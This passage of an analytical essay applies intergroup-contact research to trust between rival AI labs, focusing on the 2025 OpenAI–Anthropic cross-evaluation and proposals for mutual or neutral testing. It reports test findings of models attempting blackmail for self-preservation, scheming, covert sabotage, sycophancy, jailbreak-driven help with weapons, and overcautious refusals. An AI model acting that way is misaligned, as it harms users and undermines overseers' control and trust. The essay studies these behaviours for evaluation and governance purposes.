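An agreed slowdown in AI development would fit Sherif's definition of a superordinate goal quite well, at least for laboratories that want one. But the tasks at the camp were easier because every boy could see who was pulling on the rope, and neither group could get the truck started for itself by letting go. A laboratory that secretly kept training during a slowdown would gain from it. The boys' success in learning to work together is therefore little evidence of whether they would have trusted each other if they could have cheated secretly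 and benefited.

The tournament was also over by the time the joint tasks began, whereas the laboratories would still be competing.

### The 1953 camp and other criticisms

Robbers Cave is weak evidence by modern standards. The boys influenced each other constantly, so the experiment amounts to a single pair of groups rather than 22 independent cases. The study had no comparison camp where the staff did nothing after the tournament, so nobody knows how much of the hostility would have faded anyway. The researchers, who knew what they hoped to find, also ran the camp, provoked the conflict and recorded the results.

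A year earlier Sherif had tried a similar experiment at Middle Grove in New York State, and it failed. Gina Perry reconstructed it from archives and interviews in *The Lost Boys* (2018). The boys spent their first days together and made friends before the staff divided them into two teams. The staff then staged contests and secretly damaged the boys' belongings so that each team would blame the other. Instead the boys began to suspect the staff, and the teams stayed on fairly good terms. Sherif abandoned the study, and at Robbers Cave he kept the groups apart from the beginning.

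Critics have used the Middle Grove camp to argue that Sherif's theory was wrong, because competition did not reliably produce hostility. That criticism seems right but incomplete. The result also supports the contact hypothesis, since the most obvious difference between the camps is that the boys at Middle Grove already knew each other. Tyerman and Spencer found something similar in 1983 among British scouts, who knew each other well and competed at their annual camp without turning hostile.

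Safety researchers at rival laboratories probably resemble the Middle Grove boys more than the Eagles and Rattlers, because many of them studied together, attend the same conferences or have worked for more than one of the companies. But people who know each other can still fall out, as Altman and Amodei did.

### When the joint task fails

In every joint task at Robbers Cave, the researchers made sure that the boys succeeded. Worchel pointed out that nobody could therefore tell whether working together or succeeding together had improved relations. He designed an experiment with Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger to separate the two, and they published it in 1977.

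The participants were 494 students at the University of North Carolina, in sessions of eight to twelve. In each session the experimenter divided them at random into a Red and a Blue group and gave both groups two tasks. One was to plan the treatment of a troubled boy from his case history, and the other was to make as many words as possible from the letters of "industriously". Some pairs of groups competed for a prize of 50 cents per person on each task. Others had to combine their work to earn it, and the rest worked independently. The experimenter never announced any results, so the competing groups did not know who had won.

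Each pair of groups then merged and worked as one group on two more tasks, writing a toothpaste slogan and allocating trucks to drivers. The experimenter pretended to have a computer judge the work, but actually told a randomly chosen half of the merged groups that they had succeeded at both tasks and the other half that they had failed at both. Before and after this stage, the students rated every person in the room from 1 (like very much) to 31 (dislike very much). The table gives their average ratings of the other group. The earlier ratings were calculated from Worchel's later ratings and change scores.

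| Earlier relationship | Result of the joint tasks | Dislike before | Dislike after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competed | Success | 16.5 | 10.3 |
| Competed | Failure | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| Cooperated | Success | 12.2 | 9.4 |
| Cooperated | Failure | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Worked independently | Success | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| Worked independently | Failure | 12.1 | 10.4 |

Half an hour of competition for a dollar was enough to make the groups clearly dislike each other. When they then succeeded at joint tasks, nearly all of that dislike disappeared, and they ended up liking each other about as much as groups that had not competed. When they failed, they disliked each other more than before. Groups that had not competed liked each other better after the joint tasks whether they succeeded or failed.

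Worchel and his colleagues suggested that former competitors already had a low opinion of each other and so were ready to blame each other when things went wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers described it as speculation and did not ask the students whom they blamed. They also reported that groups with a friendly history grew closer after failing than after succeeding. That difference appeared when the students named the people they would most like as friends, but not in the ratings above, where the gains were practically equal.

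The students' choices of friends also suggest that success did not erase the division. Each student named three people. In a session of ten, a student who ignored the colours would name 1.67 people from the other group on average, since five of the nine other students belonged to it. Former competitors named an average of 1.25 after succeeding together and 0.22 after failing together.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The 9-point gap between former competitors who succeeded and those who failed is more than eight times the typical variation between sessions in the same condition. Effects that large are rare in psychology, and the contact studies with modern safeguards found nothing close to that size. The students were also strangers who met for a single session and weren't representing an employer. I expect the direction of the result to hold up better than its size.

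A follow-up by Worchel and others, *Determinants of the Effect of Intergroup Cooperation on Intergroup Attraction*, repeated the design with some pairs of groups in similar uniforms and others in different ones. After the first stage, dislike was greatest between groups that had competed in different uniforms. The researchers hypothesized that cooperation improves relations between groups to the extent that it erases their old identities. Two laboratories cannot do much to erase theirs, because their staff go back to separate employers, salaries and shares when a project ends.

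The main lesson for laboratories is that a joint project is riskier when the partners already distrust each other. If two suspicious companies try to trace an attack together and fail to find the source, each may conclude that the other held something back, whereas two companies on good terms might simply try again. Researchers could check this by comparing staff opinions after successful and unsuccessful projects, provided that someone recorded opinions before the projects began.

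Failure is harder to define for safety work than for a toothpaste slogan. A test that uncovers a dangerous flaw has succeeded technically, but the company whose model has the flaw may not see it as a success, especially if the finding becomes public.

Worchel and his colleagues wondered, but did not test, whether groups that first succeeded together could survive a later failure or even grow closer because of it. If so, laboratories should begin with a project they are almost certain to finish. But as the earlier numerical example showed, completing an easy project is weak evidence that a partner is trustworthy, so the projects least likely to damage goodwill may also be the least informative.

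### Teammates and opponents

Worchel's groups competed first and cooperated afterwards. Lowe, the economist who later reviewed registered contact experiments, compared cooperation and competition directly in *Types of Contact* (2021), an experiment with cricket leagues in rural India. He recruited 1,261 young men from different castes and randomly assigned 800 of them to eight leagues, while the rest did not play and served as a comparison group. Lowe also randomized whether a player's teammates came from his own caste group or from several, and which teams the player faced.

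Playing on the same team as men from other castes led to more friendships across caste lines, reduced favouritism when players voted on who should receive cricketing rewards, and made players better at finding profitable trades with men of other castes. Playing against them generally reduced social contact and profitable trade across caste. Taking part in a league still narrowed the differences between castes overall, which suggests that the benefits of sharing a team outweighed the harm from being opponents in this setting.

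Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, found less harm from competition than Lowe did. Some Christian teams included Muslims and others did not, and the two kinds of team played each other. These matches had no more yellow and red cards than other matches, and players on the all-Christian teams did not become more prejudiced over time. Mousa concluded that competitive contact neither worsened nor improved attitudes. Lowe's evidence on opponents is stronger because he assigned them at random, while Mousa relied on cards and on changes over the season. The two experiments suggest that meeting as opponents builds little goodwill and may reduce it.

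Laboratories resemble teammates when their staff produce one result for which both companies get the credit or the blame. For example, they could trace an attack that hit both companies or write a safety test that both will use. Exchanging warnings about threats is a weaker version, because the companies are on the same side but each does its own work.

Cross-evaluation, in which one laboratory runs its own tests on another's model, is more like being examined by an opponent. The examiners succeed by finding faults, which are then reported to the other company. The comparison with cricket is imperfect, because a laboratory gains from learning about a flaw, while a batsman gains nothing from being bowled out. But where safety is a selling point, a good result for one company can still be bad publicity for another.

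Two companies could make a cross-evaluation more like the mixed cricket teams by forming a single group of testers from both, which would run the same tests on both companies' models and write one report. If Lowe's result carries over, testers in a mixed group should have a better opinion of each other afterward than testers who examined each other's models separately. Several pairs of laboratories would have to try both arrangements before anyone could tell whether it does.

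Even if joint work made rival laboratories friendlier than examining each other's models would, it would not necessarily be the better basis for trust. A laboratory that opens its model to a rival's examiners exposes more than one that sends two engineers to a joint working group, so a rival that reports the findings fairly and does not copy the model has passed a harder test. Teammates may learn less about how the other company behaves when it could take advantage.

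### Gains that stay inside the project

Mousa mainly wanted to know whether better relations between Christians and Muslims in a football league would carry over to the rest of life. In 2014 the armed group Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq, and many of them believed that Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams and added three players to each. Some teams, chosen at random, received Muslims who had also fled Islamic State, and the others received more Christians. The leagues lasted two months.

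The effects within football were substantial. Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize. They were 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team the next season, and 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims six months after the league ended. Of the mixed teams, 15% went on to recruit Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood, so the continued contact was not only between old teammates.

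Mousa could not detect an effect outside football. Every player received an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and an invitation to a mixed evening of dinner and dancing. Players could also give the dollar they earned for completing a survey to either a Christian organisation or one that served both communities. Having had Muslim teammates made no clear difference to any of these choices. It also did not make players more willing to rely on a Muslim to receive a cash transfer for them, which was Mousa's closest measure of trust as willingness to risk harm.

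With only a few hundred players, the study may have missed an effect outside football. But Mousa also compared behaviour inside and outside football directly, and the effect inside was larger by about 30 percentage points or more. As Mousa points out, part of the gap may exist because some actions are harder than others. Voting for a Muslim player takes a moment, while driving to Mosul takes time, fuel and, for these players, some courage. The same difference in difficulty would matter between laboratories. A researcher who has worked with a rival's staff may readily answer their questions, but delaying a model release because the rival has promised to do the same is a much greater sacrifice.

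Players on mixed teams that reached the final were an exception, and behaved better towards Muslim strangers. Success without Muslim teammates had little effect. This fits Worchel's finding that the result of a joint effort matters, but Mousa, unlike Worchel, could not assign success at random. Teams whose Christian and Muslim players got on unusually well may have won more matches for that reason.

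*Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) describes a longer programme in Kaduna, a Nigerian city where riots between Christians and Muslims killed more than a thousand people in 2000. Scacco and Warren drew a random sample of 849 men aged 18 to 25 from poor neighbourhoods with a history of violence. They offered 549 of them a free 16-week computer course, in which nobody mentioned peace or prejudice, and kept the other 300 as a comparison group. About a third of the students joined classes of a single religion and the rest joined mixed classes. Each student shared a laptop with the same partner throughout the course, and in the mixed classes that partner could be of either religion.

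The students apparently made friends with their partners. In the later survey, 92% said they had been in touch with their partner since the course ended, and the answers were nearly the same in mixed and single-religion classes. But four to six weeks after the course, the mixed classes had not reduced students' agreement with stereotypes about the other religion.

Scacco and Warren argue that their study was large enough for this null result to be meaningful. They calculated that it had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Pettigrew and Tropp found. But the true average effect is probably less than half that size, and the study could easily have missed an effect that small.

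To measure discrimination, the researchers had each man play two games with other participants, whom he knew only by first names that revealed their religion. In one game he divided 100 naira, about 50 American cents, between himself and the other man. In the other he could destroy the other man's money, earning 10 naira for every 50-naira note he destroyed. The men destroyed at least some money in 66% of rounds. Men from mixed classes discriminated significantly less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes.

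The classes mainly changed the students in single-religion groups, who discriminated more than the men who had taken no course. Students from mixed classes behaved much like the men who had taken no course. Scacco and Warren suggest that spending weeks bonding with one's own group can increase discrimination, and that mixed classes help partly by preventing this.

If something similar happens in companies, a safety team that works only with its own colleagues might grow more suspicious of rivals over time, and a joint project could be worthwhile just for interrupting that. This is a large extrapolation from a computer class in Kaduna. Still, the result suggests that researchers should compare staff in joint projects both with staff on purely internal projects and with staff whose work has not changed. Otherwise, they could mistake a rise in suspicion among staff on internal projects for a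 gain in trust among staff on joint ones.

The games in Kaduna did not measure trust either. Each man decided what to give or destroy without having to rely on the other man, so he could be generous to someone he did not trust.

Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023) observe in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* that most contact experiments follow only the people who had the contact. Their own experiment in Nigeria, with farming and herding communities in conflict over land, also followed people who had not taken part. They reported more trust among participants and some sign that it had spread to others in the same communities. Trust may spread less easily within an AI laboratory, because neighbours in a village talk to each other and face the same herders every season, whereas a chief executive may hear only a short summary of a joint test from the safety team.

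## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models, 2025 to 2026

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation", and it is the best-documented case of rival laboratories examining each other.

### How the pilot worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. It left out o3-pro because that model did not work with the interface Anthropic's testing tools best supported, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

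The testers sent requests to the models through an application programming interface (API), as customers' software does, so neither company had to hand over its model weights, the numbers a competitor would need to run a copy. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model itself because these would have interfered with the tests. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) described this as special access.

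| | OpenAI testing Anthropic's models | Anthropic testing OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Behaviour measured | Following the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, avoiding false statements, scheming | Helping with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Method | Existing internal tests with few changes | Automated auditors and hand-built scenarios |
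| Main weakness | OpenAI built many of the tests around its own models | Claude models did much of the scoring |

### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

One group of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model follows the right instructions when instructions conflict. For example, a business may give a model instructions that a user then asks it to break. In one test, the model's instructions contained a secret password that simulated users tried to extract. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. In longer conversations where users pressed a model to ignore its instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models. But Claude had an advantage, because OpenAI's testers had found those conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models.

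The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do something its training forbids. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to the models, each in about 20 variations, and an automated grader scored the answers. o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude. OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap arose because the grader had misjudged Claude's answers more often than the other models'.

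The companies' models differed most on factual questions. Without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests. When asked about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as Claude, but also more false ones. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. This suggests Claude made fewer errors mostly because it answered fewer questions.

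OpenAI also tested for scheming, by which it meant lying, deliberately underperforming or gaming a task. With the evaluation company Apollo Research, it had built 13 simulated jobs in which a model had a reason to break a rule and then a chance to lie about it. In one job, the model could get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with its reasoning switched on had higher rates. Every model's average was below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies. Some models' reasoning included remarks that they were probably being tested, so the low rates may understate how often they scheme.

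### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on open-ended exploration. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, automated agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Anthropic's researchers also hand-wrote scenarios in which a model might choose to do harm, and had an investigator agent examine each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time.

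Anthropic concluded that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it measured, meaning that o3 behaved more as its developers and users would want. Anthropic was more concerned about the other three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. They were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users who asked about making drugs, developing biological weapons or planning terrorist attacks, and they often needed little persuasion.

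Every model from both companies showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them when they were wrong. In the worst cases, most frequent with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, a model came to endorse a simulated user's delusions. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong motive. All of them also occasionally reported a simulated employer's crimes to outsiders, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest.

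Claude was better than OpenAI's models at sabotaging a task unnoticed, mainly because it was better at long tasks in general. o3 refused reasonable requests in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and that using Claude to summarise and score the results could have introduced bias. Most of its tests also departed from the practices OpenAI recommends for its API, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Some relied on a feature that OpenAI does not offer to outsiders. OpenAI likewise acknowledged that it was more familiar with its own models, and warned readers against exact comparisons.

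These results are out of date as a guide to current models. *From 8B to Frontier*, a study of 22 models from nine developers, found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, misbehaved in at most 1% of runs of simulated blackmail, espionage and murder. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe newer models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments. The 2025 reports are still useful evidence of how the two companies treated each other.

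### Whether the pilot was evidence of good faith

Both companies published results unflattering to themselves. Anthropic ranked a competitor's model above its own flagship, and OpenAI reported that Claude was best at resisting users' attempts to override its instructions. A company that only wanted to advertise itself could have chosen tests it expected to win, or described the results more selectively.

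OpenAI's correction of the jailbreak scores is the most telling detail. The automated grader had given OpenAI's best models a small lead that few readers would have questioned, but OpenAI's researchers checked the answers by hand and reported that most of the lead was an error. This is evidence of integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense, although OpenAI also knew that Anthropic's researchers would read the report and might find the mistake themselves.

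In the earlier numerical example, completing a small joint task raised one laboratory's belief that its partner was trustworthy from 50% to 60%. Suppose a trustworthy partner would correct an error of this kind 70% of the time, and an exploitative one, fearing exposure, would do so 50% of the time. The correction would then raise the belief from 60% to about 68%, just past the two-thirds needed to share something sensitive. The inputs are guesses, but they illustrate that how a partner behaves during a project can be as informative as whether it finishes.

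Neither company gave up much in the pilot, though. Both already sold access to the models involved, and nobody needs a rival's consent to run safety tests on a public model. According to Lynch and colleagues, researchers had reported in 2025 that models from across the industry would resort to blackmail in experiments. For the pilot, the companies also relaxed safeguards and agreed to publish together.

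The timing also limited the damage to OpenAI. It had launched GPT-5 in early August, so the models Anthropic criticised were no longer its newest by publication day. OpenAI repeatedly mentioned GPT-5's improvements in its report, starting in the first paragraph, which may have been fair but was also good publicity.

Neither company measured trust before or after the exercise. The public signs of trust are friendly remarks by participants. OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers and said laboratories should continue to "hold each other accountable". Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, both told Zeff they favoured further collaboration. Zaremba is senior, but neither man decides when his company releases a model.

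### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after the tests ended but before the results were published. The news came out on Friday 1 August 2025, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes Wired's report that the cutoff happened on a Tuesday. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in "direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products.

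An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). The facts Wired reported are compatible with both accounts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing. It had also compared the models' answers to requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

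Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not explain how this would work. The exception is hard to apply because it depends on why the tester wants the answers. A safety researcher and a product team building a rival chatbot would both like to know how Claude replies to someone who mentions self-harm. They might send identical requests, and Anthropic could not tell from its logs alone which were for safety research.

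Zaremba told Zeff that the dispute was unrelated to the pilot and concerned another team at OpenAI. If so, Anthropic saw reassuring conduct from OpenAI's safety researchers that summer and worrying conduct from its product engineers. Mayer and colleagues would expect trust to be this specific. The episode also resembles Mousa's football league, where the gains among teammates did not clearly extend beyond football.

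The joint publication went ahead despite the quarrel, and OpenAI thanked Anthropic's researchers in its report nearly four weeks after the news broke. This is weak evidence of trust, since the work was already finished and abandoning it would have embarrassed both companies.

### The testing agreement that the companies did not complete

The two companies later tried to formalize their testing, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese-language summary, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and promised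 not to retain the other's data.

The companies apparently never signed the testing deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes a podcast's summary of the reporting, according to which "the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan nevertheless offers three reasons: testing would have exposed trade secrets, a tester could have distilled the model, and written warnings would have created legal liability. These are plausible obstacles to any such deal, but the reporting doesn't link them to this one. A change of priorities or a dispute over a single clause would fit the known facts equally well.

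On the reported terms, the agreement would have been more formal than the pilot but would not have exposed much more. It covered only models already on sale, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release. The promise about data would have been hard to check, because a company can count a tester's requests but cannot see what the tester keeps. A binding contract would mainly have provided assurance, by making a breach expensive.

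OpenAI and Anthropic completed an informal pilot within a single summer but failed to complete a formal agreement. The formality itself may have made agreement harder. Researchers running a pilot are mostly interested in the results, while lawyers drafting a binding contract have to consider every way it could hurt the company.

The failure does not show that the pilot destroyed trust or that the companies had none. In the earlier example, a failed joint task lowered one laboratory's opinion of the other only because the partner had failed to complete it. Here, nobody outside the companies knows who withdrew. If both lost interest, neither has much reason to think worse of the other.

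As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a second round of published tests between the two companies or of a revived agreement. However, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing in Washington in September that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. That work could include testing, but it is unclear from Lehane's remark whether it does.

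### Musk's proposal for tests before release

In July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both laboratories, proposed a more ambitious arrangement. He told *The Economist* that the leading AI companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. He also wanted rivals to review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

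Musk returned to the idea on 15 September, speaking by video to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. He said that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies could let competitors test their models before release, so that companies would no longer be judging their own models. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that he expected competitors to raise the alarm when they found a problem. The competitors would run their own tests, according to K-News' *Илон Маск предложил OpenAI, Anthropic, Google и Meta тестировать новые модели* (2026). Musk thought the companies could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator.

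The proposal attracted some support, and Ehsan quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft calling it "the smartest safety idea in months". But Musk combined it with an attack on the companies he was inviting to take part, ridiculing OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they would like. The criticism may be fair, but Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably wonder how Musk would use a list of Claude's faults just before the company went public.

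Musk's schedule also looks optimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to complete an agreement about models that anyone could already buy. If each pair of companies needed its own contract, the five American companies he named would need ten, and adding two Chinese companies would raise the number to 21. A single set of rules would avoid this, but all seven companies would have to accept it.

Musk considers Chinese participation essential, according to 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026). That participation would make the scheme much more useful, since a dangerous model can do harm wherever its developer is based. But the exchange would be lopsided, because several Chinese companies publish their model weights, so outsiders can already test those models without permission. *From 8B to Frontier*, for instance, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and found that it chose murder in every run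 of one simulated scenario. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes the former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who values open models because researchers can study and modify them more freely than closed ones.

American laboratories would therefore gain mainly by seeing Chinese models earlier, while Chinese laboratories would get an early look at models they otherwise couldn't examine closely. The American companies are already so worried about distillation that they would probably refuse unless a third party ran the tests.

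### Copying a model during a test

The risk of distillation in a joint test depends on how many answers the test requires and whether the rival could get them anyway.

Letting a rival test models already on sale seems to add little risk. In the pilot, OpenAI's scheming test produced 1,300 runs per model (13 jobs, 100 times each), and its main jailbreak test produced about 1,200 answers. Anthropic's open-ended investigations took roughly 5,000 turns per model, in addition to thousands of automated conversations. An ordinary business customer could easily collect that much. Contract terms prohibit a competitor from training on the answers, whether it is a customer or a tester, and a company can cap the number of requests and watch for any that don't look like safety tests.

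The objection is stronger before a model's release, because the rival would get answers that no customer has. A greater danger than distillation may be that the rival learns how good the model is, since a few hundred answers would be enough to judge it but too few to copy it. Musk's proposal would give each laboratory reliable advance notice of its rivals' progress, and some would respond by hurrying, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2022. But the same information could calm a laboratory that had overestimated a competitor.

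The laboratory running a test also has to trust the company it is testing. When it sends private test questions to a rival's API, the rival can record them and train its next model to answer them well, which would ruin the test.

### The legal cost of a warning

A company that releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing of a danger would struggle to claim later that nobody knew. Musk said "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because the first company to join acquires a written record of its model's faults while companies that stay out do not.

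This objection partly supports cross-evaluation, because a warning that a company could ignore without consequences would have little value. The company's own safety tests also leave records, so a rival's report would often repeat what the company already had on file. This was partly true of the pilot, since OpenAI said the problems Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities.

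But fear of liability could change how testers report what they find. A tester might report the most serious findings by telephone instead of in writing, or describe a serious flaw as an area for future work. The companies could guard against this by agreeing in advance on a scale of severity and on what the developer must do at each level, such as repeating the test or publishing a reason for going ahead. A developer that followed the procedure could at least show a court that it had done so.

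If a company delays a model because a competitor objected, a customer may allege that the two agreed to restrict competition. This risk became more concrete when consumers brought the antitrust lawsuit over the proposed slowdown. Stan reports that the plaintiffs quote Altman saying OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. Laboratories could reduce the risk by having testers report only facts and letting the developer alone decide whether to release. The tester should not recommend a launch date, even if it has good reasons.

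A law that applied to every developer would address Ehsan's problem more directly, because no company could avoid the record by staying out. The two laboratories disagree about how far such a law should go. According to Axios, Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports of the results, and would let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. A few weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a version that did not go as far.

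### Testers who are too harsh or too lenient

Because safety is a selling point, a lab might choose tests on which its rival is known to be weak, or describe a rare failure as typical. Even honest testing can lead to hostile publicity. IBTimes UK published *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*, and the rest of the headline mentioned terror attacks and attempted blackmail. But Anthropic had found no model egregiously misaligned, and the blackmail took place only in simulations.

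The commercial motive to find faults also makes a rival a useful tester. A company's own staff may have stopped looking for certain flaws, or may prefer not to find them just before a launch. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had covered some unusual areas outside its own research agenda. It makes sense to keep rivals as testers but restrict what they can do with the results.

Publication rules could remove much of the risk to the company being tested. The companies could settle the list of tests before anyone saw a result, so that neither could pick the most damaging ones afterwards. The developer could see a draft, correct factual errors and add a reply, but not veto publication. Both reports could appear on the same day, as they did in 2025, so that neither company faced press coverage alone. Details that would help an attacker could stay private until the developer had fixed the flaw.

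The opposite danger is that two companies test each other too leniently. Each knows that the other is writing a report about its models, so a harsh tester can expect a harsh report in return. Ehsan warns that two dominant laboratories could end up certifying each other, which would do little for safety and make it harder for smaller companies to compete. This problem becomes more serious as the companies get on better, because friendly relations that made engineers more willing to share a warning could also make them reluctant to publish one.

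The pilot gives little sign of such leniency, since both companies described serious faults. But outsiders would not know about any findings the testers left out. Anthropic responded by publishing its testing materials so that people outside the partnership could repeat the work. This works well except for tests that depend on surprise, which become less useful once developers have seen them.

Spot checks could cover the rest. Suppose an independent body secretly repeated a random tenth of the tests and always reproduced any failure in them. If a tester had hidden ten failures, each in a different test, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. For 20 hidden failures, it would be 88%. The checks would miss a single hidden failure 90% of the time, so they would detect repeated leniency much more reliably than the hiding of one important failure.

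### Neutral testers

A neutral tester would remove several of these problems, because an organisation that sells no models has no commercial reason to train its own on a rival's answers or to exaggerate a rival's faults. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the pilot that independent evaluators, such as the government institutes in the United States and Britain, add particular value.

An experiment published in August 2026 also kept each side's secrets from the other. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions nobody had used before. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains the procedure. Google ran the model in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose hardware can prove which program is running. The encrypted questions and model weights entered the enclave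 only after both organisations had approved the program. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run.

Google therefore could not prepare the model for the questions, and AVERI could not copy the weights. However, the method would not make a rival laboratory safe as a tester, because whoever grades the answers can still read and keep them, and a rival could use them to train its own model, which is known as distillation. AVERI does not pose this risk because it has no model of its own to train. One small model is also not a demanding test of the method, and laboratories may be less willing to try it on their most valuable systems.

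Independent reviewers can also check a company's conclusions without repeating all its tests. Anthropic assessed whether its own models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. In October 2025 it published the assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and one by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, so readers could compare all three.

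Neutral testers depend on laboratories for access and often know less about building frontier models than a competitor does. A developer that can choose its tester may also choose a lenient one. Public funding and assigning testers at random would help, as would the embedded evaluators Amodei has proposed, who would see more of a company's work than any visiting tester.

Neutral testing also gives the laboratories less evidence about whether they can trust each other. If AVERI tests Claude, OpenAI can learn whether Claude is safe, but Anthropic learns nothing about how OpenAI behaves when it has a chance to take advantage. Verifying safety may be all the laboratories need to make decisions about releases. If they also want to know how far they can rely on each other, they could leave unreleased models to neutral testers and keep examining each other's released models directly, under publication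 rules that still leave each company some room to treat the other badly.

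## Sharing threat information through the Frontier Model Forum

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a larger and more permanent arrangement for passing on warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta have since joined. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese company.

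On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum had also tried sharing less sensitive material by briefing researchers at other member companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's published reports about malicious users.

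The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table is an inference, because the Forum has not described what members risk by sharing.

| Category | Examples | What the sender may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, deceptive inputs, poisoned training data | A weakness that rivals could publicise |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | How well it monitors its own systems |
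| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous action | How far its newest models have advanced |

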